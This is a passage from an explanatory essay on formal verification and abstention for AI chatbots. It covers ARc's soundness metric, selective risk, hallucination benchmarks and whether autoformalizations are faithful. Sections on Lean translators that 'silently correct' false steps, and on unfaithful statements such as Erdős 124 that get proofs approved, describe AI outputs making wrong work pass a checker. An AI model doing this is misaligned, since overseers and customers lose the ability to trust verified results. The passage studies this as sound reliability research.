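Measured soundness is one minus the share of all decisions that are wrongful approvals. For ARc that is 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. The 1,510 answers that ARc did not approve raise this figure, because none of them can be a wrongful approval. Of the 179 answers it did approve, 169 (94.4%) were right. An approved answer therefore had about a 1 in 18 chance of being wrong, compared with about 1 wrongful approval per 170 decisions overall.

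Amazon's researchers chose this measure because their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of messages a day, and want to know how likely any given message is to end in a wrongful approval. The researchers acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, so they also report the share of right answers approved. They argue that 99.4% soundness makes approvals reliable enough to reduce the burden of human review. But a reviewer deciding whether to skip the approved answers needs to know what share of them are wrong, which is 5.6%.

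Measured soundness can also fall when a checker improves. Extended thinking raised the judge's coverage from 25.8% to 39.7% and lowered its selective risk from 8.0% to 7.3%, but its measured soundness dropped from 97.9% to 97.1% because it approved so many more answers.

The researchers aimed for at least 99% soundness and, among the systems that reached it, preferred the one that approved the most right answers. Randomly discarding two thirds of the thinking judge's approvals would leave about 224, about 16 of them wrong. Measured soundness would be 99.0%, and the share of right answers approved would be 18%. By the researchers' standard, even this random procedure would, on average, beat both ARc settings that met the target. Discarding the judge's least confident approvals would presumably work better than discarding at random, but the researchers didn't test that.

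### The break-even cost of a wrong approval

Which system is preferable depends on what a mistake costs. Let a right approval be worth 1, a wrong one cost L, and a withheld approval count as 0. The value of a system on this benchmark is then

right approvals − L × wrong approvals

For ARc at its strictest this is 169 − 10L, and for the thinking judge it is 622 − 49L. The two are equal when L is about 11.6. Below that, the judge does better because its 453 extra right approvals outweigh its 39 extra wrong ones. Above it, ARc does better until L reaches 16.9, where its ten wrong approvals cancel all its right ones. Above 16.9, approving nothing is better than using either.

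| Cost of a wrong approval (L) | Judge, extended thinking | ARc, three translations agree | LINC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 377 | 119 | 70 |
| 10 | 132 | 69 | 65 |
| 12 | 34 | 49 | 63 |
| 15 | −113 | 19 | 60 |
| 19 | −309 | −21 | 56 |

The last row uses the penalty that matches the refund desk's 95% threshold. On these figures, the airline shouldn't rely on ARc with unreviewed rules.

ARc is best between 11.6 and 16.9 only if the comparison is limited to ARc and the judge. With LINC included, the judge is best up to about 11.4 and LINC is best from there to 75, so ARc is never best. However, this result depends on LINC's single wrong approval in 76, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true selective risk of about 6%. That would be no better than ARc's. LINC also produced no verdict on 696 of the 1,689 decisions.

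ARc's selective risk is also uncertain. Its 10 errors in 179 approvals are compatible with a risk of about 3% to 10%, and the judge's 49 errors in 671 approvals with about 5% to 10%, so ARc's approvals may be no more reliable than the judge's. The true uncertainty is larger than these ranges because each item appears three times. ARc's 10 wrong approvals could come from as few as four items, and the researchers don't analyze them individually.

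The break-even points also move with the share of right answers among those submitted. ARc approved 14.9% of the right answers and 1.8% of the others. The judge approved 55.0% and 8.8%. If those rates stayed the same while the mix changed, the results would be:

| Share of submitted answers that are right | ARc's selective risk | Judge's selective risk | Judge better below | Neither worth using above |
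|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.7% | 13.8% | L = 5.7 | L = 8.3 |
| 67% (the benchmark) | 5.6% | 7.3% | L = 11.6 | L = 16.9 |
| 90% | 1.3% | 1.7% | L = 52 | L = 75 |

A good chatbot is right far more than two-thirds of the time, so the bottom row may be closer to practice. In that row, both ARc and the judge would be worth using at the refund desk, and the judge would be better at a cost of 19. But a good chatbot's remaining mistakes are probably subtler than a dropped condition or a "yes" turned into a "no". The researchers warn that their mechanical errors may not resemble the ones models make.

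The judge is also out of date, and newer models should approve more correct answers at the same risk. ARc uses language models as translators, so it should gain from better ones too, but a better translation of a customer's question won't help if the relevant rule is missing.

### Recovering coverage by reviewing rules and revising answers

In a small case study, human review of the rules led ARc to approve more right answers and fewer wrong ones. With an automatic formalization of Ryanair's refund policy, ARc approved 13 of 62 test answers, 2 of which were wrong. After someone spent several hours correcting the rules, it approved 20, all of them right. The share of right answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. However, the reviewer had seen some of the test cases while correcting the rules, and only about a third were held back. Twenty approvals without an error are also compatible with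 a selective risk of up to 14%.

The other remedy is to let the chatbot revise a rejected answer using ARc's feedback and resubmit it. With reviewed policies from six businesses, the share of approved answers rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds. On the ConditionalQA items, with unreviewed rules, the share rose from 10.5% to 23.6% after ten rounds. Within five rounds, revision led to approval for 69% of the answers that had left out a condition (the Satisfiable verdict), but only 25% of those that ARc's translators had interpreted in different ways.

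ARc graded these revised answers itself, so the higher approval rates don't show how many of the new approvals were right. Each resubmission also gives the checker another chance to approve a wrong answer. If a checker wrongly approves 1.8% of bad answers and each attempt is independent, the chance that it approves at least one of ten wrong attempts is about 17%.

The 14 unanswerable questions are an independent check because people labelled them. After up to ten rounds of revision, ARc had approved answers to 1 of the 14, three judges voting together had approved answers to 9, and a single judge, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, had approved answers to all 14. The sample is small, but the gap is wide and favours ARc more clearly than any result in the main comparison. An airline that plans to have its chatbot rewrite answers until they pass therefore has a better reason to use a solver than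 an airline that checks each answer once.

### Comparing systems at the same coverage

It is hard to compare the reliability of systems that answer different shares of questions, because answering fewer usually lowers the risk of error by itself. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first looks more reliable, but the second might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers.

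Researchers therefore draw a risk–coverage curve by lowering the confidence threshold step by step and plotting the selective risk at each level of coverage. In the invented refund desk example, the risk rises from zero at 30% coverage to 1.9% at 90%. Some researchers summarize the curve by the area under it, where smaller is better. To compare two systems fairly, they look at the risk of both at the same coverage.

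ARc and the judge nearly match at only one point in Amazon's results. ARc with a single translation covered 20.4% of the items at a risk of 7.8%, while three judges in agreement covered 23.4% at a risk of 7.6%, so the solver brought no visible gain in reliability at this level. ARc's stricter settings had lower risk, but also lower coverage than any judge in the experiment.

Models trained to abstain raise the same difficulty. Wei and colleagues' TruthRL produces a model with one fixed level of coverage, which is a single point on the graph. Zhang and colleagues compared that point with simple thresholding, where the model always produces an answer but the system releases it only if a separate confidence score is high enough. They also tried a method called TAPS, which first trains the model only to be accurate and then applies a threshold. They tested all three methods on three open models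 with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using three sets of factual questions that the models answered from memory.

The table shows average selective risk over the nine combinations. Within each row, all three systems answer the same share of questions.

| Abstention training | Risk after that training | Threshold on the original model | Accuracy training, then threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
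| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

UCPO is a recent form of reinforcement learning that adjusts the reward for abstaining during training. A plain threshold on the untrained model beat both UCPO and the older R-Tuning. TruthRL beat the plain threshold by about 4.5 points but scored slightly below TAPS.

To find out where TruthRL's advantage came from, Zhang and colleagues split the risk into two parts. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and has to withhold 30 answers. If 25 of the 30 are wrong ones, 15 errors remain among 70 answers, a risk of 21%. The model can improve by withholding more of the wrong answers, or by getting more questions right in the first place. If training corrects 5 of the 15 remaining errors, the risk falls to 14% even though the model chooses what to withhold no better than before. In general,

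risk = r₀/c − G − D × (1 − c)/c

where r₀ is the original error rate, c is the coverage, G is the net number of corrected answers divided by the number of answers given, and D is the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong.

TruthRL's D averaged 84.3%, about the same as the 84.6% reached by a threshold based on semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. Abstention training looks much more effective when compared with a threshold based on the average probability of the words, which reached 59.5%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from G, meaning that it had learned to answer better. Ordinary accuracy training gives the same benefit, and lowered the risk in 81 of 90 comparisons, by 3.6 points on average.

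The confidence score in the table comes from a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether the answer is right. Accuracy training often weakened the other confidence scores, especially in Llama 3.1 8B, but the probe remained effective because the researchers refitted it after training. Refitting requires answers marked right or wrong.

TAPS with the probe had lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, which covered three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining. Its lead came from Qwen3 8B, a model that reasons before answering, where its risk was 5 points lower. On the other two models its risk was 0.3 points higher, effectively a tie.

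A threshold is also easier to adjust. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with rewards for abstaining of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine cases. An airline that wanted fewer errors during a storm could get them at once by moving a threshold, but not by changing that reward. RLEC, which He and colleagues trained to follow a threshold in the prompt, also allows such control, but Zhang and colleagues didn't include it.

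A second experiment from October 2026 also favours a separate selector. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3 14B to predict whether the original model's answers were right. They compared it with a simpler filter that asks the original model whether its answer is true and calibrates the reply. On general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, both released about 40% of the answers at a threshold of 65%. Of the released answers, 23.0% were wrong with the filter and 16.2% with the selector. At a threshold of 85%, the filter released 2 answers out of 2,000, while the selector released 21%, of which 11.3% were wrong.

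They also trained the answering model itself to abstain, in four variants. One variant nearly matched the selector's average coverage (31.0% against 30.9%), but 25.7% of its answers were wrong, compared with 14.5% with the selector. The comparison was uneven because the selector learned from 2,000 questions and the reinforcement learning used 504. However, the reinforcement learning took 24 hours of computing, while the selector took 2.

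The selector did badly on questions from another source. On NQ-Open, which collects questions that people typed into Google, it answered 9.5% of the questions and got 43% of those wrong. By Terven and colleagues' scoring, a system that never answered would have done better. Grading accounts for part of this result, because a program counted an answer as wrong unless it exactly matched a reference answer. In a sample from both question sets, a reviewer accepted 40 of the 62 answers that the program had rejected. Correcting those labels left the selector ahead of the filter, but didn't show that it was better than never answering on NQ-Open.

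### How often the leading models abstain and err in 2026

The models in those two experiments are small, and their error rates of 10% to 40% are weak evidence of how often the best commercial systems err. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that penalizes wrong guesses on difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, runs it on new models as they appear, and the models answer from memory. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the error penalty is 1.

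In November 2025, the best models had net scores only slightly above 0 on *AA-Omniscience*, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By the start of November 2026, the highest net score on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* was 54, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The real improvement is larger than the difference between these scores, because the new version dropped questions that had become too easy.

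Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46. If partial answers count as unanswered, we can calculate approximate coverage and selective risk for both models from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | "Hallucination rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 63% | 7% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 90% | 24% | 69% |

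The last column shows the hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis defines as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. Fable 5.1's rate of 69% means that when it didn't get a question right, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Overall, about a quarter of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score isn't among the top three. This implies that it got at most about half the questions right, so some of its low rate comes from answering less.

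Under the scoring used for ARc, Gemini 4 Carbon is preferable to Fable 5.1 once a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Carbon's answers stop being worth having when a wrong answer does about 13 times as much harm as a right one does good, and Fable 5.1's at about 3 times. Neither model would suit the refund desk, where the ratio is 19, although an airline would give the model its policy to read and most of its questions would be easier.

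These results again show each system at only one level of coverage, and Fable 5.1 may be able to do better if the answers to withhold are chosen differently. To match Carbon, it would have to withhold answers to a further 27% of the questions, and about two thirds of those answers would have to be wrong. A good confidence score might achieve that, but the benchmark doesn't test it.

Answering more often has not always helped. On the earlier version of the questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 was more accurate than its predecessor, Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%), but also had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). For every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so the net score stayed level. If the penalty for a wrong answer had been above 1, Fable 5 would have scored higher.

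Developers now have some incentive to care about this. Kalai and colleagues had complained that the main leaderboards reward lucky guesses. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on these questions 10% of the weight in its overall ranking of models, and a low hallucination rate another 5%. Carbon therefore earns about 10.3 points from this test and Fable 5.1 about 8.4, although Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly.

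## Does the formal statement mean what the question asked?

At ARc's strictest setting, 10 of its 179 approvals were wrong, probably because the extracted rules or the translated answers meant something different from the English text, rather than because of a solver error. A solver can't detect such a mismatch because it processes only the formulas. Researchers call a translation **faithful** if the formula means the same as the sentence.

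A formula can be well formed and provable without being faithful to the original statement. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) gives three Lean versions of a standard theorem, "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." The numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends, form a compact set.

| Version | What the formula states | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A | In a nonempty compact set, some point x has a value at least as high as every point y | True and faithful |
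| B | The same, without the word "nonempty" | False, because an empty set has no points |
| C | In a nonempty compact set, every point y has some point x with a value at least as high | True but trivial, because x can be y itself |

Lean accepts all three as well-formed, and it can prove A and C. A user who sees only that the proof succeeded can't tell whether the theorem has any content.

### Four kinds of mistranslation

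Version B shows how a correct sentence can become a false formula. Mathematicians take it for granted that the set has at least one point, but a formula has to include that condition. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) calls this "error induction". In an answer, it mainly reduces coverage, because a sound checker won't confirm a false formula. It is more dangerous in a rule, because the solver treats the rules as true and may derive wrong answers from them.

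The opposite failure is silent correction, in which a wrong sentence becomes a true formula. In one of Cornish and colleagues' examples, a step in a calculation assumes that 3^x = 5. They made the step wrong by changing a 45 to 51. Kimina, a model trained to write Lean, treated x as a real number when it translated the correct step, but as a natural number when it translated the wrong one. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the assumption is impossible and any conclusion follows from it, including the wrong one.

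A translation can also introduce contradictory premises when the original is correct. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, used AI agents to translate the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a US government reference work, into Lean. One entry gives approximate positions for the zeros of a function called the Fresnel integral, ordered by distance from the origin. The Lean version ordered them by how far to the right they lie. No such list exists, because the region contains zeros arbitrarily close to its left edge, so none can come first. The premises therefore contradicted each other, and an agent proved the theorem from the contradiction. The proof compiled, and every language model that judged the translation accepted it.

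A wrong formula can also produce the right verdict. Suppose a question asks whether any whole number is greater than 3, and the translator writes "less than 3". A solver answers "yes" to both. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, study mistakes of this kind, such as a reversed comparison. A developer who tests a translator only by the final answers will miss these mistakes until one changes an answer.

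### The wrong version of Erdős problem 124

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures project is translating them into Lean. On November 30, 2025, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a thread on a forum for Lean users, reported that an AI system called Aristotle had proved problem 124 "all by itself". Within an hour, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone familiar with the problem first had to confirm that the formal statement was correct.

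The problem starts with a few bases of 3 or more for which the fractions 1/(base − 1) add up to at least 1. For example, the bases 3, 4 and 7 give 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these bases, using each power of each base at most once. In one version of the problem, Erdős allowed 1 as a power (it equals 3^0, 4^0 and 7^0), and Aristotle proved this version. An earlier version, from a 1996 paper by Erdős and three colleagues, excludes 1 and is much harder. Boris Alexeev, who had run Aristotle on the problem, agreed that it had solved a version of the problem but not the main one, which was still open at the time.

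The Lean proof was valid, and no improvement to the kernel would have helped. The formal statement did not match the problem that mathematicians cared about. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) distinguishes three causes of such mismatches: the translator misread a clear statement, the original statement left out a detail, or the original statement was not what its author intended. Each is harder to fix than the one before for someone who knows Lean but not the subject.

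Other Erdős problems have had similar trouble. *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (2025) reports that the existing Lean statement of problem 707 was wrong "for a subtle reason". The researchers let ChatGPT write the entire proof but checked the statement themselves. To support the translation, they also proved several facts that the main proof didn't need. The published wording of problem 728 was too vague to show what Erdős had meant. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), people had to settle on a reading before they could accept the problem as solved.

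AI provers can also expose flawed statements. The Formal Conjectures project occasionally runs them on its collection, and a run may solve a problem or show that its statement needs revising. Work on the Lean version of problem 978 revealed that the English version lacked several conditions.

### Translators that repair mistakes

Silent correction matters most when a check is meant to find errors. Suppose the refund rules give a passenger $45 and the chatbot promises $51. If the translator changes the promised amount to $45 in the formal statement, the solver will approve a wrong reply.

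Cornish and colleagues measured this with 12,784 steps from correct solutions to mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 changed each step slightly to make it false, and eight models, including GPT-5.2 itself, translated both versions into Lean. An automatic prover then tried to prove or refute every translation. The translator had made an error if the prover refuted the translation of a correct step or proved the translation of a false one. Three language models judged that 97.8% of the changes had made the step false, and people who checked a sample mostly agreed.

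Four of the translators were small models trained to write Lean, and all four often corrected errors silently. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, silently corrected the most errors on the three harder sets of problems. Four general models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did this much less. Cornish and colleagues suggest that training a model to produce provable statements also teaches it to repair false ones.

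The test gives only a lower bound on unfaithfulness, because a translator that wrote "0 = 0" for every correct step and "0 = 1" for every false one would get a perfect score.

### Translating Texas law into logic and back

One check is to translate the formula back into English and see whether the meaning has changed. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, did this with 150 Texas traffic rules and 77 rules on hunting and fishing. A language model translated each rule into logic. A second call to the model, which saw only the logic, translated it into English, and a third call translated that English version back into logic. A solver then searched for a situation in which the two formulas would give different results. If there was none, the rule passed.

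When a rule failed, a language model identified the first faulty translation, and the system redid that translation and any later ones, up to three times. To test whether passing indicated a faithful translation, the researchers used a separate small model to compare the original rule with its English back-translation. They recorded "drift" if the model labelled the two contradictory or unrelated. The table combines the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, so nearly every rule appears twice.

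| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that passed | 258 of 453 (57%) | 378 of 453 (83%) |
| Drift among rules that passed | 39 (15%) | 57 (15%) |
| Drift among rules that failed | 47 of 195 (24%) | 23 of 75 (31%) |
| Drift among all rules | 86 (19%) | 80 (18%) |

After repair, rules that failed the check drifted about twice as often as those that passed, so failing is some evidence of drift. The ratio ranged from about 1.4 to 2.5 across the two models and two sets of rules. But after the repairs, 120 more rules passed and only 6 fewer drifted. This is partly because many repairs, including more than half of Claude's, changed only the last translation, which is used just for the comparison. A higher pass rate therefore doesn't mean that the formulas have become much more faithful.

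One of the researchers also judged 25 formulas by hand without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and 1 had a minor error. Of the 11 that had failed, 8 were faithful and 3 had minor errors. The difference could easily be due to chance, and most of the failures in this sample were false alarms.

If the first translation drops a condition, the back-translation will probably lack it too. The two formulas will then agree, and the method won't catch the omission.

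### When several translators agree

ARc relies instead on agreement between translators, which catches random slips and many ambiguous sentences but not mistakes that the models share.

Acar and Goldweber (2026) show in *Safe Autoformalization* how the most popular translation can be unsafe. Their example is the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." One candidate formula accepts any valid credentials. A second requires both sides to present certificates, a third adds an approved network address, and a fourth adds a signed token that authorizes payments specifically. If the service must follow a card-industry standard that requires proof of payment authorization, only the fourth is strict enough, even if most models vote for another.

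They use a solver to sort the candidates from strict to permissive. A language model then starts with strict candidates that satisfy the rule and considers more permissive ones. At each step, it judges whether the extra cases the next candidate allows would still satisfy the rule. A wrong "yes" can let a violation through, but a wrong "no" only makes the result stricter than necessary, which is still safe to enforce.

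Experts found that, on 20 AWS security rules, a majority vote chose an unsafe formula in 5 cases and the new method in none. When the same language model judged each candidate on its own, without the ordering, it chose an unsafe formula in 5 cases and rejected every candidate in another 6. With only 20 cases, the new method's true failure rate could be as high as 14%. The researchers confirmed 3 unsafe choices in a further 152 cases, and there may be more, because they inspected only the cases a language model had flagged.

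### Numerical tests and contradictory premises

A computer can test many formulas by plugging in numbers. Mei and Douglas' system picks points where both sides of an equation should agree, calculates both values and compares them. This exposes wrong signs and constants that a language model may overlook.

Numerical testing can also expose errors in the original text. One problem in a public collection states that a certain approximation to any suitable function has an error of at most C|z|^(m+1), with the same constant C for every m. For the function e^z and m = 1, the error is |z|, so C would have to be at least 1/|z|, which grows without limit as z approaches zero. The Lean version translated this false claim faithfully, and only the numerical test revealed the error.

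Numerical tests don't apply to definitions, limits or infinite sums. They also miss a formula that is correct but covers too few cases, because the formula gives the right result at every point tested.

Mei and Douglas use a vacuity check to detect contradictory premises. After an agent proves a theorem, the system replaces the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, it did not depend on the conclusion, and the premises probably contradict each other. This check caught the error in the Fresnel theorem that every judge had missed. ARc's Impossible verdict has a similar purpose, but ARc's solver can look for the contradiction directly, while the Lean check needs a finished proof.

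Mei and Douglas combined these checks with two reviews by language models and rejected any statement that failed any check or review. They tested this on 471 statements about mathematical functions, of which 182 were correct. Some of the others contained deliberate errors.

| Method | Accepted | Accepted but wrong | Correct statements rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined checks | 105 | 5 (4.8%) | 45.1% |
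| LeanScorer, which has GPT-5.5 judge each part separately | 93 | 10 (10.8%) | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 178 | 28 (15.7%) | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 232 | 72 (31.0%) | 12.1% |

The third column is the selective risk of the translation step. The combined checks have the lowest risk, but they also reject nearly half of the correct statements. LeanScorer is the fairest comparison because it accepted about as many statements as the combined checks did. Twice as many of the statements it accepted were wrong, although the numbers are small.

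Checking that a formal statement matches its source can take longer than proving it. Of the reference work's 8,833 equations, the agents had stated 1,326 in Lean and proved 1,142, but only 641 of the statements had passed the checks. At least 501 of the proved statements therefore might not match the book.

### Testing what a formula implies

Mohammad and Sheikh check whether a formula matches a sentence by testing what the formula implies. If the sentence is about every continuous function on a compact set, the formula should imply the same result for a particular function on the numbers from 0 to 1. It shouldn't imply things that follow only from a distorted version of the sentence, such as one with a missing condition. A language model generates the consequences, a second model translates them into Lean, and an automatic prover tests whether the formula implies them.

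The test set contains 2,183 pairs of sentences and formulas, many with errors introduced by fixed rules. At a setting that wrongly flagged 3% of the faithful formulas, the method caught 89.6% of the unfaithful ones. A language model acting as judge caught 63.3% at the same false-alarm rate, and checking whether a formula was provable caught 41.2%. Checking only that a formula was well formed caught 11.4%.

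They then used the method to improve a translator. For each sentence, the translator wrote four formulas and the system kept the one with the best score. If the scores were low, the system showed the translator a consequence that had come out wrong and prompted it to try again. On sentences with naturally occurring errors, the share of unfaithful translations fell from 19.4% to 10.3%, and to 8.7% with eight formulas per sentence. About one translation in ten was still unfaithful, which is too many for a refund desk with a target of 95% correct approvals.

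The paper also gives an example of an error that the method missed. The original theorem is about groups, but the translation replaced them with monoids, which are like groups except that an operation can't always be undone. The theorem says that if a map preserves the operation and sends only the neutral element to the neutral element, then it sends no two elements to the same place. Mohammad and Sheikh treat the change as a matter of convention with no provable consequences, but the monoid version is false. One counterexample maps the whole numbers under addition to "yes" and "no" under "or", sending 0 to "no" and every positive number to "yes". Only 0 maps to "no", the neutral element for "or", but 1 and 2 both map to "yes". This counterexample could have exposed the mistranslation, so the method has more room to improve than its developers suggest.

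### Judges trained by a solver

When a trusted formula exists, a solver can determine whether a new one is equivalent to it. Singh and colleagues used such checks to train a judge for cases where no trusted formula exists. They collected several thousand translations of problems that had trusted formulas and had a solver label each translation as equivalent or not. They added deliberately altered formulas that still gave the right verdict, then trained a 27-billion-parameter language model to predict the labels from only the problem and the translation.

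The researchers scored each method by how often it ranked a randomly chosen equivalent translation above a randomly chosen non-equivalent one. The trained judge scored 96.1%, and agreement among five translations scored 86.3%. The solver's verdict alone scored 50%, no better than chance, because the researchers counted only errors that left the verdict unchanged. On a smaller set of examples, back-translation scored 57.8%. The trained judge was less reliable on unfamiliar styles of logic and scored 64.2% on the hardest one.

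The judge also learned to follow the reference formulas, which don't always match how a reader would understand the sentence. The researchers asked a panel of language models which of a set of disputed translations captured the sentence's meaning. The trained judge predicted the solver's labels far better than an ordinary language model did (90.7% against 65.4%), but it predicted the panel's majority opinion less well (67.9% against 77.8%).

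Even the best general models have trouble finding every defect. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to match each phrase of a mathematical text with the corresponding part of the Lean version. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, judged whether translations were faithful with a balanced accuracy of 93.1% (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful translations). But it found all the defects in only 34.3% of the unfaithful translations, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. Someone who fixed only the defects it reported would often still have an incorrect formula.

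The researchers also withheld the surrounding text, which left 85 translations with more than one reasonable reading. GPT-6 Astra identified the ambiguity in only 28.2% and usually gave a definite verdict for the rest. When given the missing text, it judged nearly all of them correctly. An airline's translator has the same problem when a customer writes "my flight was changed" without saying whether the airline or the customer changed it.

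### What human reviewers miss

People can ask what the writer meant, which no automatic check can do, but expert reviewers also miss errors. Feng and colleagues describe a theorem from a linear algebra textbook that covers both real and complex numbers. The Lean version in ProofNet, a collection curated by experts, covered only complex numbers until other experts noticed the error and corrected it.

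Mei and Douglas found many more such cases. They ran their checks on 617 pairs of English and Lean statements that had been treated as correct, drawn from six research projects. Experts reviewed whatever the checks flagged and confirmed 205 defects, equal to a third of the pairs. Of these defects, 21 were in the English.

Careful review is also slow. Feng and colleagues' four annotators spent about eight months of combined working time on roughly 600 items, although they marked individual phrases as well as giving a verdict. An airline can review a few hundred refund rules this carefully, but not every customer message.

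### Measuring translation errors separately from proofs

All of these defences rely at some point on a language model or a person. Acar and Goldweber acknowledge that any method "must trust some judgment that a formula captures a natural-language specification." For a question in ordinary language, a solver therefore guarantees only that the answer follows from the rules if the translation is faithful, and no proof shows that it is. For a customer, the result has an error rate, much like a calibrated model's answer.

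Supporters of verified components can reply that the remaining error is easier to deal with because it is separate from the reasoning. A mathematician can judge whether OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem is the right one by reading the statement and its definitions, without reading the proof. An airline can correct a faulty refund rule once for all later answers. It can also measure the remaining errors by having clerks check approved translations. As with answers, if they check about 300 and find them all faithful, that supports an upper limit of 1% on the error rate, provided that the sample represents later messages.

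I find no flaw in this reply as far as it goes, but the airline has to measure the right thing.

A misstated problem is often easier to prove, so the error rate can be much higher among approved answers than among all translations. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 formalized problems are misstated in a way that makes them easy, and that an AI system proves 80% of those but only 2% of the others. It then produces 40 proofs of misstated problems and 19 of the intended ones, so 68% of its proofs answer the wrong question even though only 5% of the problems were misstated.

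The measurement also depends on people agreeing about what a sentence means. In Mohammad and Sheikh's study, two experts independently labelled 384 translations, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some sentences have no single right formula to measure against, and the only remedy is to ask the writer what they meant.

An airline can avoid part of the problem by replacing the free-text message with a form. If the customer enters a flight number and the airline's records show whether the flight was cancelled, no model has to translate the question. The rules still need a faithful translation, but people can review that translation before anyone uses it.

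## What happens to questions that fall between or outside the verified domains?

Another advantage of a refund form over free text is that everything sent through it is a refund request. A help desk that accepts free text also gets messages about lost bags, seat upgrades and pets. The **domain gate** is the part of the system that decides whether a question belongs to a verified component's domain. It can be a keyword list, a trained classifier or a prompted language model, and it normally hasn't been proven correct.

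According to AWS, Amazon's policy checker, ARc, analyzes only text relevant to the policy and ignores the rest. It can't tell whether a reply is off-topic, so customers who want to detect that have to add a separate feature called topic policies. ARc also supports only US English, and if part of a submission is encoded, it may skip the whole submission, including the plain text.

ARc stops a question about the weather, because a refund policy has no variables for weather. A question that uses the policy's words about something else is harder to catch. Suppose a customer writes, "I cancelled my lounge membership. Do I get a refund?" The policy has variables for cancellations and refunds, so a translator may fit the message into them. The solver then confirms "yes" by a valid deduction from the rule about cancelled flights, even though that rule doesn't apply to lounge memberships.

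### How the gate limits the whole system

These invented numbers show how much a few such questions matter.

| | Belong to the domain | Don't belong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions received | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Admitted by the gate | 270 | 14 | 284 |
| Answered by the component | 135 | 7 | 142 |
| Answered wrongly | almost none | 7 | 7 |

The gate admits 90% of the questions on the component's subject and only 2% of the others, and the component makes almost no mistakes on that subject. Even so, 7 of the 142 "verified" answers (about 5%) are wrong. A better solver or a more careful review of the rules wouldn't prevent any of these errors. Measured soundness, the figure Amazon prefers, would still be 99.3%, because it divides the seven errors by all 1,000 questions.

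The error rate also depends on where the airline installs the component. In the next table, the gate and component stay the same, and only the share of questions within the component's domain changes.

| Share that belong | Right answers | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 405 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 225 | 5 | 2.2% |
| 30% | 135 | 7 | 4.9% |
| 10% | 45 | 9 | 16.7% |

A component that works well on a page headed "Refunds" can therefore do badly inside a general assistant, although nothing in it has changed.

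To bring the risk down to 1% in the original example, the gate could admit at most 2 or 3 of the 700 off-topic questions, or about 0.4% instead of 2%. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would require testing the gate on about 770 off-topic questions without it wrongly admitting any. The test questions would also have to resemble the off-topic questions that customers send later, which is hard to arrange because those can be about anything outside the verified domains.

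### When a gate can learn what lies outside

Machine learning researchers study this problem as out-of-distribution detection. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) consider a learner that trains only on examples from inside the domain and must later sort a mixture of inside and outside cases. They ask under what conditions the learner's error is sure to approach the lowest achievable as the number of training examples grows.

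A system may not be able to separate questions inside a verified domain from those outside it if the two groups overlap. For example, "My flight was changed" may belong to the refund domain if the airline made the change, but not if the customer did. The best way to handle such a message depends on how often customers mean each thing, which the system can't learn from examples of only one group.

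Fang and colleagues prove that even when the groups don't overlap, one common type of neural network can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Their results are more encouraging for restricted settings, such as images whose content and style differ clearly from the training images. They conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere.

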